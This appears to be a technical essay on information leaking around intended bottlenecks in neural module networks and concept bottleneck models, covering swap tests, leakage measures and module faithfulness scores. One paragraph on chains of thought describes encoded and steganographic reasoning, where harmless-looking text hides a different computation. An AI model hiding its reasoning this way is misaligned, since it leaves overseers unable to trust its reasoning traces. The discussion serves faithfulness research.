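# Information leakage around intended bottlenecks in modular and decomposed reasoning

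## What modules, bottlenecks and faithful traces are

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to produce the answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers. Some of the questions need little more than a look at the scene ("Does it appear to be rainy?"). Others, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", require a system to locate things and then do something with them, such as count them. Ten people answered each question, and a system's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave that answer. The score does not depend on how the system reached it.

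A neural module network answers a question about an image in steps. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. The system assembles a new network for each question from a stock of small reusable networks, called modules, each named for one step of reasoning. A parser turns the question into a program, which is an arrangement of modules that some papers call a layout, and an executor runs the program on the image. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module locates red shapes and another locates circles. A third shifts the highlighted region from the circles to the area above them, a fourth intersects that area with the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether anything is left.

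The training data are triples of question, image and answer, with no labels for what the circle module should output. Andreas and colleagues trained the modules jointly on the answers and expected the training objective to make each one specialize in its own job. Training that scores only the final answer is called end-task supervision.

### The program as an explanation

Modular networks were appealing in large part because a program and its intermediate outputs form a trace that a person can read. If the answer is wrong, the trace should show which step failed. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network whose object-locating modules pass on only attention masks, which assign each image region a number between zero and one. The network scored 99.1% on CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about computer-rendered scenes, and the paper argued that a person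 could inspect the network's reasoning at every stage. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) stored intermediate results on a stack so that modules would behave like functions in a computer program and exchange only arguments and returned values.

Both designs contain an intended bottleneck, a point where only certain information is supposed to pass. A step's declared input is the information the program assigns to it, which is some part of the question plus the outputs of earlier steps. Leakage occurs when information outside a step's declared input influences its output.

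Information can leak even through a narrow channel. A mask limits the format and amount of information one module can pass to the next, but a mask over only the red cars fits through the same channel as a mask over all the cars. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies two terms from information theory to a related family of networks. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it keeps all the information about that variable, and minimal if it contains no other information. A representation must be both to be a bottleneck in the full sense.

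Whether a trace explains the answer depends on its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst case when a judge relies on it. They also insist that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, even for networks built to be readable. Module networks went some years with little such checking. In 2018, Hu and colleagues noted that earlier papers had offered layouts and attention maps as explanations, but that to their knowledge nobody had evaluated whether these were meaningful to people.

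### Three cars, one of them red

An image shows three cars, of which only the first is red, and the question is "How many red cars are there?" The program is count(filter[red](find[car])). An object detector has drawn a box around each car, and find and filter each output one probability per box. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) use the phrase "red car" to describe how such a program can go wrong. The vector that find receives for the word "car" may also carry the attribute "red", and find may then learn to pick out only the red cars.

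| Step | Declared input | Intended output | Output when find leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[car] | the word "car" | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| filter[red] | the word "red" and the output of find | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| count | the output of filter | 1 | 1 |

In the last column find has done the work of two modules, filter has changed nothing, and the answer is still right.

The arithmetic shows why end-task supervision does not penalize this. Write pᵢ for the output of find on box i and sᵢ for the score that filter gives the box for being red. In the simplest version that Subramanian and colleagues describe, filter multiplies the two and count adds up the products, so the predicted answer is

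ŷ = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃.

The loss compares ŷ with the correct answer, 1, and depends on find and filter only through ŷ. With the intended modules, p = (1, 1, 1) and s = (1, 0, 0), which gives ŷ = 1. With the leaking find, p = (1, 0, 0), and ŷ = 1 for any s whose first entry is 1. Both solutions minimize the loss, so gradient descent does not move from one to the other.

The derivative of ŷ with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ, and the leaking find module has set p₂ and p₃ to zero. The filter module therefore gets no training signal from the two cars that are not red, which are the examples it would need to learn to reject them, and it can keep passing its input through unchanged.

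Reusing the find module for other questions can break the tie only if the module has no access to the rest of the question. The same module also serves "How many cars are there?", and there a find that drops two cars produces a wrong answer. If its only input from the question is the word "car", find has one output per image, and that output must work for both questions. A leaking find can return (1, 1, 1) when the question contains no color and (1, 0, 0) when it contains "red", so both answers are right and reusing the module no longer corrects it.

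End-task supervision does penalize the collapse of find and filter into one module in some programs. Subramanian and colleagues discuss the sentence "All the dogs are black", whose program checks whether the count of all dogs equals the count of black dogs. If find kept only the black dogs in both places, and filter and count worked exactly, the two counts would always match and the network would judge the sentence true of every image. End-task supervision misses only leaks that don't change the answers. Even so, they show a network that correctly judged this sentence false of an image while its find module missed one of the dogs, an error they attribute to the collapse. Newer systems show the same mismatch between answers and steps. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code about images, warns that a valid program can still route irrelevant evidence through plausible steps,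 and *Journey Before Destination* (2025) makes a similar point about written chains of visual reasoning that end in a correct answer.

### A test for leakage

Both versions of find lead to the same answer, so a test has to examine the module's own output. A fixed-input swap test keeps the module's declared input and the image fixed, changes the rest of the question, and checks whether the output changes. For example, find[car] can be run on the three-car image as part of "How many red cars are there?", "How many blue cars are there?" and "How many cars are there?" The intended module returns (1, 1, 1) every time, but the leaking one returns (1, 0, 0) for the first question and, if none of the cars is blue, (0, 0, 0) for the second. The test doesn't require humans to annotate where the cars are.

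To state it formally, let O be the module's output, D its declared input, V the image and R the rest of the question. Then leakage means

I(O; R | D, V) > 0.

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much an observer who knows the declared input and the image can learn about the module's output from the rest of the question. It is zero exactly when O and R are independent given D and V. This text introduces the formalization for module networks. For a module that always gives the same output for the same full input, the quantity equals the uncertainty remaining in O once D and V are fixed. Suppose half the questions about the three-car image ask for red cars and half for all cars. The measure is 0 bits for the intended find, which has one output, and 1 bit for the leaking find, which has two equally likely outputs.

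Several details matter when somebody runs the test:

- V has to mean the raw image. In the network that Subramanian and colleagues studied, the encoder processes the boxes and the sentence together, so the vector for each box may already contain information about the question. Holding those vectors fixed would hide part of the leak.
- The declared input of filter includes the output of find. A tester who wants to know whether filter leaks must feed it the same mask each time, or a change that began in find will look like a leak in filter.
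- The tester has to write the alternative questions. Agrawal and colleagues collected three questions per image, and if only one of them mentions cars, then D and V already determine R and the measure is zero however badly the module leaks.

The test is also one-sided, because a changed output shows leakage but an unchanged output over a few swaps shows only that those swaps had no effect. The strict inequality is a harsh standard, since even a shift of a thousandth in one probability counts as leakage. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because almost any method fails a yes-or-no version. It seems sensible to treat leakage the same way and give more weight to how far the output moves than to whether it moves at all.

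Fixing V also limits the formula to leaks from the question. If the count module ignores its mask and counts the red cars from the pixels, the leak comes from the image. To detect it, the tester would have to hold the mask fixed and change the image.

Work on concept bottleneck models uses "leakage" in a related sense. These networks first predict human-readable concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then use the concepts to predict a label, such as its species. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, describe leakage as predictive signals bypassing the concept bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form, task leakage, as the network's representation of a concept carrying more information about the label than the true concept does: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C;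 Y), where Ĉ is the representation, C the concept's true value and Y the label. The leaking find would count as a leak under this definition too, because its mask encodes the number of red cars and a true map of the cars does not. But the comparison requires the true concept values, and it doesn't show which route the extra information took. The swap test checks one particular route without needing those values.

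A model can score low on either kind of measure even when its bottleneck doesn't work as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed two leakage scores for four concept-based architectures, using one training run of each. ECBM scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, far below the others, because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A find module that returned (0, 0, 0) for every image would also pass every swap.

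Leakage is not always a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the annotated concepts omit something the task requires, such as scales for recognizing reptiles, a strict bottleneck lowers accuracy and some leakage is benign. The same applies to a module network whose program has no step for part of the question. The harm depends on what people use the trace for. The leaking find module does not affect someone who wants only the number of red cars, but someone who reads its output as a count of all the cars in the image gets one instead of three.

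### Leakage and wrong concepts

A module can compute the wrong thing even when it receives only its declared input. Suppose that every training question asks about red cars and that no truck in the training images is red. The find[car] module could then learn "vehicle" instead of "car" and mark trucks as well as cars without causing wrong answers in training, because filter removes the trucks. It would still pass the swap test, because its output doesn't depend on the rest of the question.

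Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call failures of this type reasoning shortcuts. They study systems in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and logical rules derive the answer. Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops whenever it should, so the confusion does not increase its training loss. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the street, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights may drive on. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an example in which the only label for two images of digits is their sum. If the sum is 10, nine pairs of digits fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label does not distinguish between them.

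Both failures persist because the answer does not fully determine the intermediate steps, but they need different repairs. Withholding the word "red" from find closes the leak but does not correct the wrong concept in the truck example. Labeled examples help with wrong concepts, and the same paper argues that one labeled image per digit is enough to choose among the nine pairs.

Subramanian and colleagues propose a measure, module-wise faithfulness, that covers both failures. It measures how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from the module's name and declared input, with human annotations as the standard. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against human-provided gold labels in faithfulness tests because such labels reflect what people think a model should do. This objection is weaker for modules, since a name like find[car] already specifies the expected output, and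 annotated boxes check for that output. It still applies in part, because on an image where all three cars are red, the leaking find returns (1, 1, 1) and matches the annotation perfectly, whereas swapping "red" for "blue" would expose the leak.

### Subcalls and chains of thought

Language models raise the same problem in two settings. In the first, a system splits a question into parts and sends each part to a separate call of a language model, a subcall. The declared input is the subquestion, plus any earlier answers the plan assigns to it, and the intended bottleneck is the boundary of the call. If the prompt also contains the original question, that question can shape the subcall's answer, much as "red" shapes the output of find. Factored decomposition prevents this by leaving the original question out. In the second setting, a model writes a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes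 before its answer, and people treat it as a record of the reasoning. The intended bottleneck is the ordinary meaning of the words, but the words can also carry hidden content. In encoded reasoning, no human reader can understand the text. In steganographic reasoning, innocuous-looking text serves as the scratchpad for a different computation. The swap test works almost unchanged for subcalls, where a tester keeps the subquestion and changes the original question. It has to be redesigned for chains of thought, because the declared and hidden content share the same words, so a tester would have to change the wording while preserving the meaning.

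## How a module comes to read the whole question

A module can leak only information that reaches it. Whether find[car] can respond to the word "red" depends on how the network turns the question into the numbers that find works with. Designers changed this method several times between 2015 and 2020. In the earliest networks, a module received one word, and the rest of the question reached the answer by a separate route. Later networks fed the rest of the question into the module itself.

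### One word per module, with a second path to the answer

In the 2015 network of Andreas and colleagues, a word selects a module's weights. The module attend[dog], which later papers would write as find[dog], has its own weight vector and applies it at every position of the image to produce a heatmap:

h = θ_dog ∗ V,

where V stands for the image features, θ_dog for the weights and ∗ for convolution. The network for the VQA benchmark had 1,995 such word-specific instances across all its module types. No other word of the question appears in the formula, so attend[dog] returns the same heatmap for every question about a given image. It would pass the swap test by construction.

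A module could still learn the wrong concept, like the find[car] module that marks trucks. Andreas and colleagues called the module labels "a notational convenience" and pointed out that nothing fixes or even initializes the cat detector to detect cats rather than couches. Nothing forces combine[and] to compute an intersection either.

Such a narrow text path loses information. The parser reduces both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to what(fly), although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues added a second component, an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word and updates a vector as it goes. It read the whole question and predicted its own answer. They added it both to recover the lost grammar and to supply prior knowledge. For example, when the image is poor, "brown" is a reasonable guess for the color of a bear and "green" is not. A later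 review, *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), calls this component a "blind LSTM" because it answers from the question alone.

The final prediction was a geometric average of the two answer distributions, with weights that depended on the text and the image. The paper describes the average in words. A formula that fits the description is

p(y) = p_M(y)^λ · p_L(y)^(1−λ) / Z,

where p_M is the modules' distribution over answers, p_L is the LSTM's, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

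The LSTM leaks information at the last step, where the whole question influences the answer even though the program assigns that answer to the final module. The LSTM does not change the heatmaps directly, but because Andreas and colleagues trained it together with the modules, it can also affect what they learn. For example, in a question about a bear's color with only two possible answers and λ set to one half, the modules might be undecided, at 0.5 each for brown and black, while the LSTM gives brown 0.9. The combined prediction is then 0.75 for brown, although the modules contributed nothing to the choice.

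The training signal changes too. Under this formula, the gradient on the modules' score for the correct answer is λ(1 − p(correct)). If the bear is brown, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, whereas undecided modules trained alone would get 0.5. If the bear is black, the gradient is 0.375. So the modules learn mostly from images that contradict the LSTM's guess, and their output may become a correction to that guess rather than a reading of the image.

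### What the ablation shows

Andreas and colleagues reported accuracy on test-dev, the part of the VQA test set that researchers use during development. The two baselines without modules came from earlier work.

| Network | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules alone | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| LSTM alone | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| LSTM with image features, no modules | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
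| Modules and LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

Without the LSTM, the network loses 12.1 points and scores below a baseline that gets no image. The full network's accuracy on photographs is therefore poor evidence that its modules work. The modules do seem to add something, because the full network beats the LSTM alone by 6 points overall and by 12.7 on the "other" questions, which ask about such things as objects and attributes. They add no visible gain on yes/no questions. An LSTM that gets image features but has no modules recovers 4.9 of the 6 points gained overall, so much of that gain may come from having the image.

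Subtracting the LSTM's score of 48.8 from the full network's does not give the modules' share, because the LSTM that earned that score is not the one inside the full network. The scores are also weak evidence of whether the modules do their named jobs. A network whose attend[dog] highlights every dog can still lose points because the parser dropped a plural. Andreas and colleagues blamed overfitting for the weak yes/no results, after looking at accuracy on the training set. The table also can't be used to tell whether the LSTM made the modules worse, because the ablation compares only answers. That would require comparing heatmaps from modules trained with and without the LSTM.

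The same paper reports a result on SHAPES that the bypass can't explain. SHAPES is a synthetic dataset of 244 yes/no questions about simple arrangements of colored shapes, with 15,616 images. Always giving the more common answer scored 63.0%, and an LSTM with image features scored 65.3%, so knowing the question helps very little. The module network scored 90.6%, so its modules must have extracted something from the images. Andreas and colleagues found that the examples they inspected looked right, but they did not measure how often the intermediate outputs were right.

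### The bypass moves inside the network

The next design made the bypass harder to separate from the modules. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, let the network choose among several candidate layouts for each question. For photographs they also added the question vector directly to the answer scores:

log p(y) = (A·h_q + B·m)_y,

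where h_q is the LSTM's vector for the whole question, m is the output of the last module, and A and B are learned matrices. They wanted the network to know things like "most bears are brown", and they wrote that the change "allows the question to influence the answer directly".

With the 2015 average, a reader could at least compare the modules' own distribution over answers with the LSTM's. After the 2016 change, as the paper notes, the last module no longer produces one. It produces a vector that has meaning only after the network combines it with the question. Feng's course slides, *Neural Module Networks*, describe a similar step in the conference version of the 2015 network, which adds the LSTM's output to the last module's representation before two further operations produce the answer.

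Inside the modules, the text path was still narrow. The 2016 find module computes

find[i] = softmax(a ⊙ σ(B·vⁱ ⊕ C·W ⊕ d)),

where vⁱ is a vector for word i, W holds the image features, and a, B, C and d are weights that every use of find shares. (The symbols ⊙ and ⊕ are elementwise multiplication and addition, and σ sets negative values to zero.) The output depends on one word and the image, as before. What had changed was that the word now arrived as a vector that a general-purpose find module takes as input, instead of selecting a separate set of weights. A module built this way accepts any vector of the right size, including one computed from the whole question. Andreas and colleagues again warned readers about the names, this time in a footnote saying that the behavior of their primitive functions, unlike that of the primitives in formal semantics, is unknown.

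### Weights over the question's words

The main complaint about these networks was that they depended on a parser. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) observed that the parse fixes the structure of the network and that later stages cannot recover from its errors, and it described the averaging with an LSTM as a workaround. For example, the 2015 network parsed "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" as be(people, likely), so the modules had no access to "work day".

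Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, removed the parser at test time. Their network predicts the program itself, one module after another, and for each module it also predicts a set of weights over the words of the question. Later papers call these weights utterance attention. The text input of module m is a weighted sum,

x_txt = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the embedding of word i, a learned vector that is the same wherever the word occurs, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to one. For "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?", find should get most of its weight on "matte ball" and the next module, relocate, on "size".

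The embeddings carry no context, but the weights do. The network computes them from LSTM states:

uᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂h_t), αᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Here hᵢ is the state of the LSTM that reads the question, at word i, and h_t is the state of a second LSTM that writes the program. Both can depend on the whole question, so extra information can enter a module through the weights in two ways. The weights can spread to words that belong to another step, and their sizes can vary. For example, a find module might get 0.9 of "car" and 0.1 of "red" in one question, and 0.7 and 0.3 in another. It then receives two different vectors built from the same two words, and the difference may reflect anything else in the question.

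Nothing in the training discourages either. Hu and colleagues first trained the network to imitate layouts derived from the dataset's annotations, which specified which module should come next. The training losses the paper describes include no such target for the weights over words, so training could change them in whatever way lowered the answer loss. Hu and colleagues wrote of each module that "we do not restrict its behavior during training", and said they had named the modules after their input and output types and potential function.

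In one example from Hu and colleagues, a module's attention weights include a word that belongs to another step. The question was about one of CLEVR's rendered scenes. A find module was supposed to locate a metallic red thing, and another module would then look to the right of it, but the weights for find also included the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggested that the network concentrated its search on the left half of the image because a later step would look to the right. They presented this as an interesting ability of the attention mechanism. It is leakage by the definition used here, since "right" belongs to the later step, although the claim that the word moved the search to the left is their interpretation of one example. Anyone who prints the weights can at least see this leak.

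The design with the looser text path was more accurate overall. On CLEVR, with the same expert layouts, the older design with fixed word assignments scored 72.1% and the new one 78.9%. Further training that let the network search for its own layouts raised the new design's score to 83.7%. Hu and colleagues credited the soft attention for the improvement over fixed assignments. That is plausible, but other parts of the modules had also changed, and the new design initially did worse on questions comparing colors (52.5% against 74.4%) before the extra training raised its score to 82.8%.

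In this design, putting all the weight on a single word would keep the other words out of the module's text input. If α is 1 for "car" and 0 elsewhere, the text input is exactly the embedding of "car", which is the same in every question. The softmax never gives any word a weight of exactly zero, but it can come very close.

### Why a weight of one stopped isolating a word

The Stack Neural Module Network, the 2018 design by Hu and colleagues that stores intermediate results on a stack, uses almost the same sum:

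c_t = Σₛ cv_{t,s} hₛ.

The weights cv_{t,s} again add up to one over the words of the question, and c_t is the text input at step t, but hₛ replaces the plain embedding. hₛ is the state of a bidirectional LSTM at word s, which joins a vector from a forward pass over the question up to that word with one from a backward pass from the end of the question to that word. Such vectors are called contextualized representations because the network computes each word's vector from the whole input.

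If one word gets all the weight, c_t equals that word's hₛ, which can contain information from every other word. For example, the question "How many llamas are eating?" has the program count(filter[eating](find[llamas])). At "llamas", the forward pass has not yet reached "eating", but the backward pass has, so the hₛ for "llamas" can contain information about "eating".

A small example is enough to show that a find module could use this. The 2018 Find module multiplies image features by text features and then combines the products. Let L be 1 for a region that contains a llama and 0 otherwise, let N be 1 for a region where nothing is eating and 0 otherwise, and let r be the trace that "eating" leaves in the vector for "llamas". A module of this form can compute

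score = L − r·N.

For "How many llamas are there?", r is 0 and every llama scores 1. For "How many llamas are eating?", r is 1 and a llama that isn't eating scores 0. The module's weights are the same in both cases, and all the attention is on "llamas", so checking the attention would not reveal the leak. The example proves only that the leak is possible. A trained LSTM might keep r at zero, but end-task supervision does not encourage this.

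The stack does not help with this, because it restricts what modules pass to one another and c_t does not travel through it. The network's controller computes c_t from the question and delivers it directly to Find, Transform, Filter, Answer and Compare. Only And, Or, Scene and the do-nothing module do not receive it. The controller also uses a vector for the whole question, plus the previous text input, to decide where to put the weights and which modules to run. Because Answer receives c_t, it could in principle learn that bears are usually brown. In the 2015 network, a separate LSTM learned such regularities and could be removed in an ablation, but this network has no comparable part to remove.

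Context also has legitimate uses. Hu and colleagues illustrate their network with a question that first mentions a small gray block and then asks whether any spheres are to the left of "it". The plain embedding of "it" is the same in every question and carries no information about blocks. A contextualized vector for "it" can encode what the word refers to, but it can also encode what the rest of the question asks for, and the formula cannot let through only the first.

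### Encoders that mix the sentence into everything

By 2020 module networks were using large pretrained encoders. Subramanian and colleagues studied two such networks. Their text network answers questions about passages in DROP, a dataset that requires operations such as counting and sorting, and encodes the question and passage with BERT, a pretrained language encoder. Their visual network judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs from the NLVR2 dataset, and is built on LXMERT, which encodes a sentence and image regions together. Both encoders are Transformers, in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. An LSTM has to pass information about "eating" through each word between it and "llamas", while a Transformer can transfer it in one layer, however far apart the words are.

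The text input in the visual network has the familiar form x = Σᵢ pᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is LXMERT's vector for token i. Subramanian and colleagues supplied programs and weights pᵢ derived from human annotations instead of learning the weights in training, so find[dog] put all of its weight on "dog". This prevents the weights from drifting to other steps' words, as they did in 2017, and the only remaining problem is what the vector for "dog" contains. In one example, find[llamas] failed to select any of the llamas in a picture. They think the module could detect the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence and was in effect searching for eating llamas, of which there were none. This is a single picture and they say "presumably", but the attention weights were correct, so they are unlikely to be the cause.

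Subramanian and colleagues also reintroduced a version of the 2015 bypass in the text network, through a module called extract-answer that predicts the answer directly from the contextualized representations. A program can consist of this module alone. They included it for questions that the other modules could not express, and warned that it trains the encoder to reason internally, while the more readable modules get no training on those questions.

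There is another path in the visual network, through the image, because the vectors for the boxes are contextualized too. The appendix of the paper gives the formulas for the modules that use these vectors:

find = W₁ᵀ[x; v] + b₁
filter = p ⊙ (W₁ᵀ[x; v] + b₁)

Here x is the text input, v holds the box vectors, [x; v] joins the two, and p is the output of the previous module. So the find and filter modules receive the sentence twice, once through the word vector and once through the boxes.

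The second path may even be the more important one. Because find is a linear function of the joined vector, its score for box i splits into a text part and an image part:

sᵢ = a·x + c·vᵢ + b₁,

where a and c are the two halves of W₁. The attention sum gives one text vector for the whole module, so x is the same for every box, and the difference between two boxes is

sᵢ − sⱼ = c·(vᵢ − vⱼ).

As printed, the formula lets the assigned word only raise or lower the scores of all the boxes together, so find[dog] and find[cat] would rank the boxes in the same order if the box vectors depended only on pixels. Any preference for the things the sentence mentions must therefore come from box vectors that already contain information from the sentence. The code may include a nonlinear step that the formula omits, which would weaken this conclusion. Even so, replacing the contextualized word vector with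 a plain embedding would leave the sentence's information in the box vectors, so a repair has to act before the encoder runs. Subramanian and colleagues' remedy does this by blanking out the unattended words and having LXMERT compute the module's input from the rest.

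## Measuring whether modules do their assigned jobs

A trained module may not use extra information even when a path for it is open. Checking this requires comparing the module's output with the task the program assigns to it. In 2018 Hu and colleagues had people rate how clear their network's reasoning was and tested whether people could spot its failures from the module outputs. Subramanian and colleagues collected the correct output of each module for several hundred examples and scored the modules against them.

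### Gold programs and annotated outputs

The annotations cover 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 questions from DROP. For NLVR2, experts drew boxes around the objects that each find, filter, relocate and with-relation step should return. Relocate moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue, and with-relation keeps the objects that stand in a stated relation to others. For DROP, the annotations mark spans of the passage. The correct output of find[touchdown] is every touchdown in the passage, even if the question asks only about the longest.

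During scoring, the network runs a gold program from annotation instead of one from its own parser, so that the parser's mistakes don't lower the modules' scores. If the parser produced find[cats] for a sentence about dogs, a find module that correctly located every cat would still fail to match the annotated dogs. Subramanian and colleagues also trained the visual network on gold programs, so a badly predicted program cannot explain its failures.

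The scores therefore apply only to the modules, while someone who reads a trace also depends on the program being right. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced most of the modules in the text network, gives an example of a wrong program. For "How many touchdown passes did Tom Brady throw in the season?" the parser produced count(find), but the passage states the number, so the program could give a wrong answer even if both modules worked perfectly.

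### Scoring boxes

The visual modules choose among 36 boxes that an object detector, Faster R-CNN, proposes for each photograph. The annotators could draw boxes anywhere, so their boxes don't line up exactly with the detector's. Subramanian and colleagues compared boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and treated a pair as aligned if this exceeded 0.5. For example, two squares ten units wide are aligned if one is shifted sideways from the other by three units (70/130 = 0.54), but not if it is shifted by four (60/140 = 0.43).

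A module selects a box if it assigns the box a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that align with an annotated box. Recall is the share of annotated boxes that align with a selected one. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The two numerators count different boxes because the detector often draws several boxes around one object. If it draws five boxes around the only dog and the find module selects all five, precision is 5/5 and recall is 1/1. If recall counted selected boxes in its numerator, it would be 5/1.

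The main results average F1 over examples, and this average cannot be computed from the average precision and recall. One network has an average precision of 0.39, an average recall of 0.39 and an average F1 of 0.11. This can happen when high precision and high recall occur on different examples. If one example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, both averages are 0.55, but F1 is 0.18 on each example.

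Even a perfect module could not reach an F1 of 1, because it can only select from the boxes the detector proposes, and for some annotated objects no box overlaps enough. Subramanian and colleagues calculated that the proposed boxes allow at most a precision of 1, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.89. The maximum F1 varies by module, from 0.75 for relocate to 0.95 for with-relation.

### Scoring passages

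A text module returns a probability for each token of the passage. The faithfulness score is similar to a cross-entropy loss:

I = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ pⱼ),

where the outer sum runs over the annotated spans and the inner sum over the tokens j in span i. The inner sum is the probability that the module gives to the whole span. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a passage mentions three field goals. With natural logarithms, a find module that divides its probability equally among them scores 3.30. One that puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on each of the others scores 9.23. One that puts half its probability on unrelated words and divides the rest equally among the three field goals scores 5.38. The score thus rises more when find does the work of find-max-num, the module that is supposed to pick the longest, than when find puts half its probability on unrelated words.

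Because the probabilities add up to one, the best possible score for N spans is N ln N, which is 0 for one span but 3.30 for three. Subramanian and colleagues give no overall limit for DROP like the 0.89 for NLVR2, so a score such as 6.5 is useful mainly for comparison with another network's score on the same questions. Comparing scores between papers is risky even when the annotations are the same. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reused the DROP annotations and reported an overall score of 46.3 for its baseline. The baseline's scores for individual modules range from 0.9 to 30.6, so the overall score cannot be their average. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, the overall scores all lie within the range of the module scores.

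### Three ways to count

Every NLVR2 program uses `count` near the top. Even `exist` relies on counting, because it checks whether the count is at least one. The training signal from the answer has to pass through `count` to reach `find` and `filter`, so the design of `count` affects what they learn. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs of `count`, each of which takes a list p from the previous module, with one probability per box.

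Layer-count also receives the feature vectors of the boxes, v, and computes

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(p·v))).

Here p·v is the sum of the box vectors weighted by their probabilities, FF₁ and FF₂ are feed-forward networks, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. The only declared input of `count` is p, so information can leak through v. The box vectors can carry information about the sentence as well as the image.

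In count(filter[black](find[dogs])), count could take over the work of find and filter. Suppose the encoder has already put a 1 in some coordinate of the vector for each black dog and a 0 for every other box, and filter passes on 0.5 for every box. That coordinate of p·v is then half the number of black dogs, and the later layers can learn to turn it into the count without find or filter having to distinguish between boxes. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, the Layer-count network correctly counts three objects although find gives meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes.

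Sum-count adds up the probabilities, Σpᵢ. It has no weights to train and no access to v, so it cannot recognize dogs itself. The derivative of the count with respect to each pᵢ is 1, so an error in the count directly changes the training signal for every box. But addition can overcount. Three boxes around the same dog count as three dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add one to the count even if none of them contains a dog.

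Sum-count can also push find toward outputs that score badly. To make three boxes around one dog add up to 1, find can select one box or give each a third. If it gives each a third, no box exceeds 0.5 and the dog counts as missed. This may be why Sum-count has the lowest recall of the three designs (0.31) and the highest precision (0.49), though Subramanian and colleagues did not test this.

Graph-count corrects for duplicate boxes without looking at their contents. Its mechanism comes from *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018). It links every box to itself and every other box, and gives the link between boxes i and j the weight pᵢpⱼ. The weights add up to (Σpᵢ)², so the square root of the total equals the plain sum, Σpᵢ. Graph-count then removes links between overlapping boxes and scales down the remaining links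 of boxes that seem to show the same object.

For example, three boxes each have a probability of 1, and the first two surround the same dog while the third surrounds another. The nine links between boxes, including each box's link to itself, add up to 9, whose square root is 3. Graph-count removes the two links between the duplicates. It halves the four links between the duplicates and the third box, which now add up to 2, and the two links from each duplicate to itself, which now add up to 1. The third box's link to itself is still 1, so the total is 4, and its square root is the correct count, 2.

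Real boxes overlap partially and real probabilities are rarely 0 or 1, so Graph-count learns the shapes of a few increasing functions that adjust the overlaps and probabilities. These functions have fewer than 300 parameters in total and can learn, for example, to reduce a probability of 5% to almost 0. The box positions are technically extra information too, but they don't reveal whether a box contains a dog or a chair.

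Subramanian and colleagues reported the results under several scoring rules:

| Counting module | Accuracy (%) | F1, averaged over examples | F1, all boxes pooled | F1, averaged over module uses | F1, near misses not penalized in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
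| Best possible with these boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Layer-count is almost as accurate as LXMERT without modules, which scores 71.7%, but its modules have the lowest F1 under every scoring rule. When all boxes are pooled, only about 7% of the boxes its modules selected matched an annotation. Choosing the most accurate of these modular networks would therefore mean choosing the one with the least reliable trace. Whether Sum-count or Graph-count scores higher depends on the scoring rule, so the evidence does not favor either for faithfulness.

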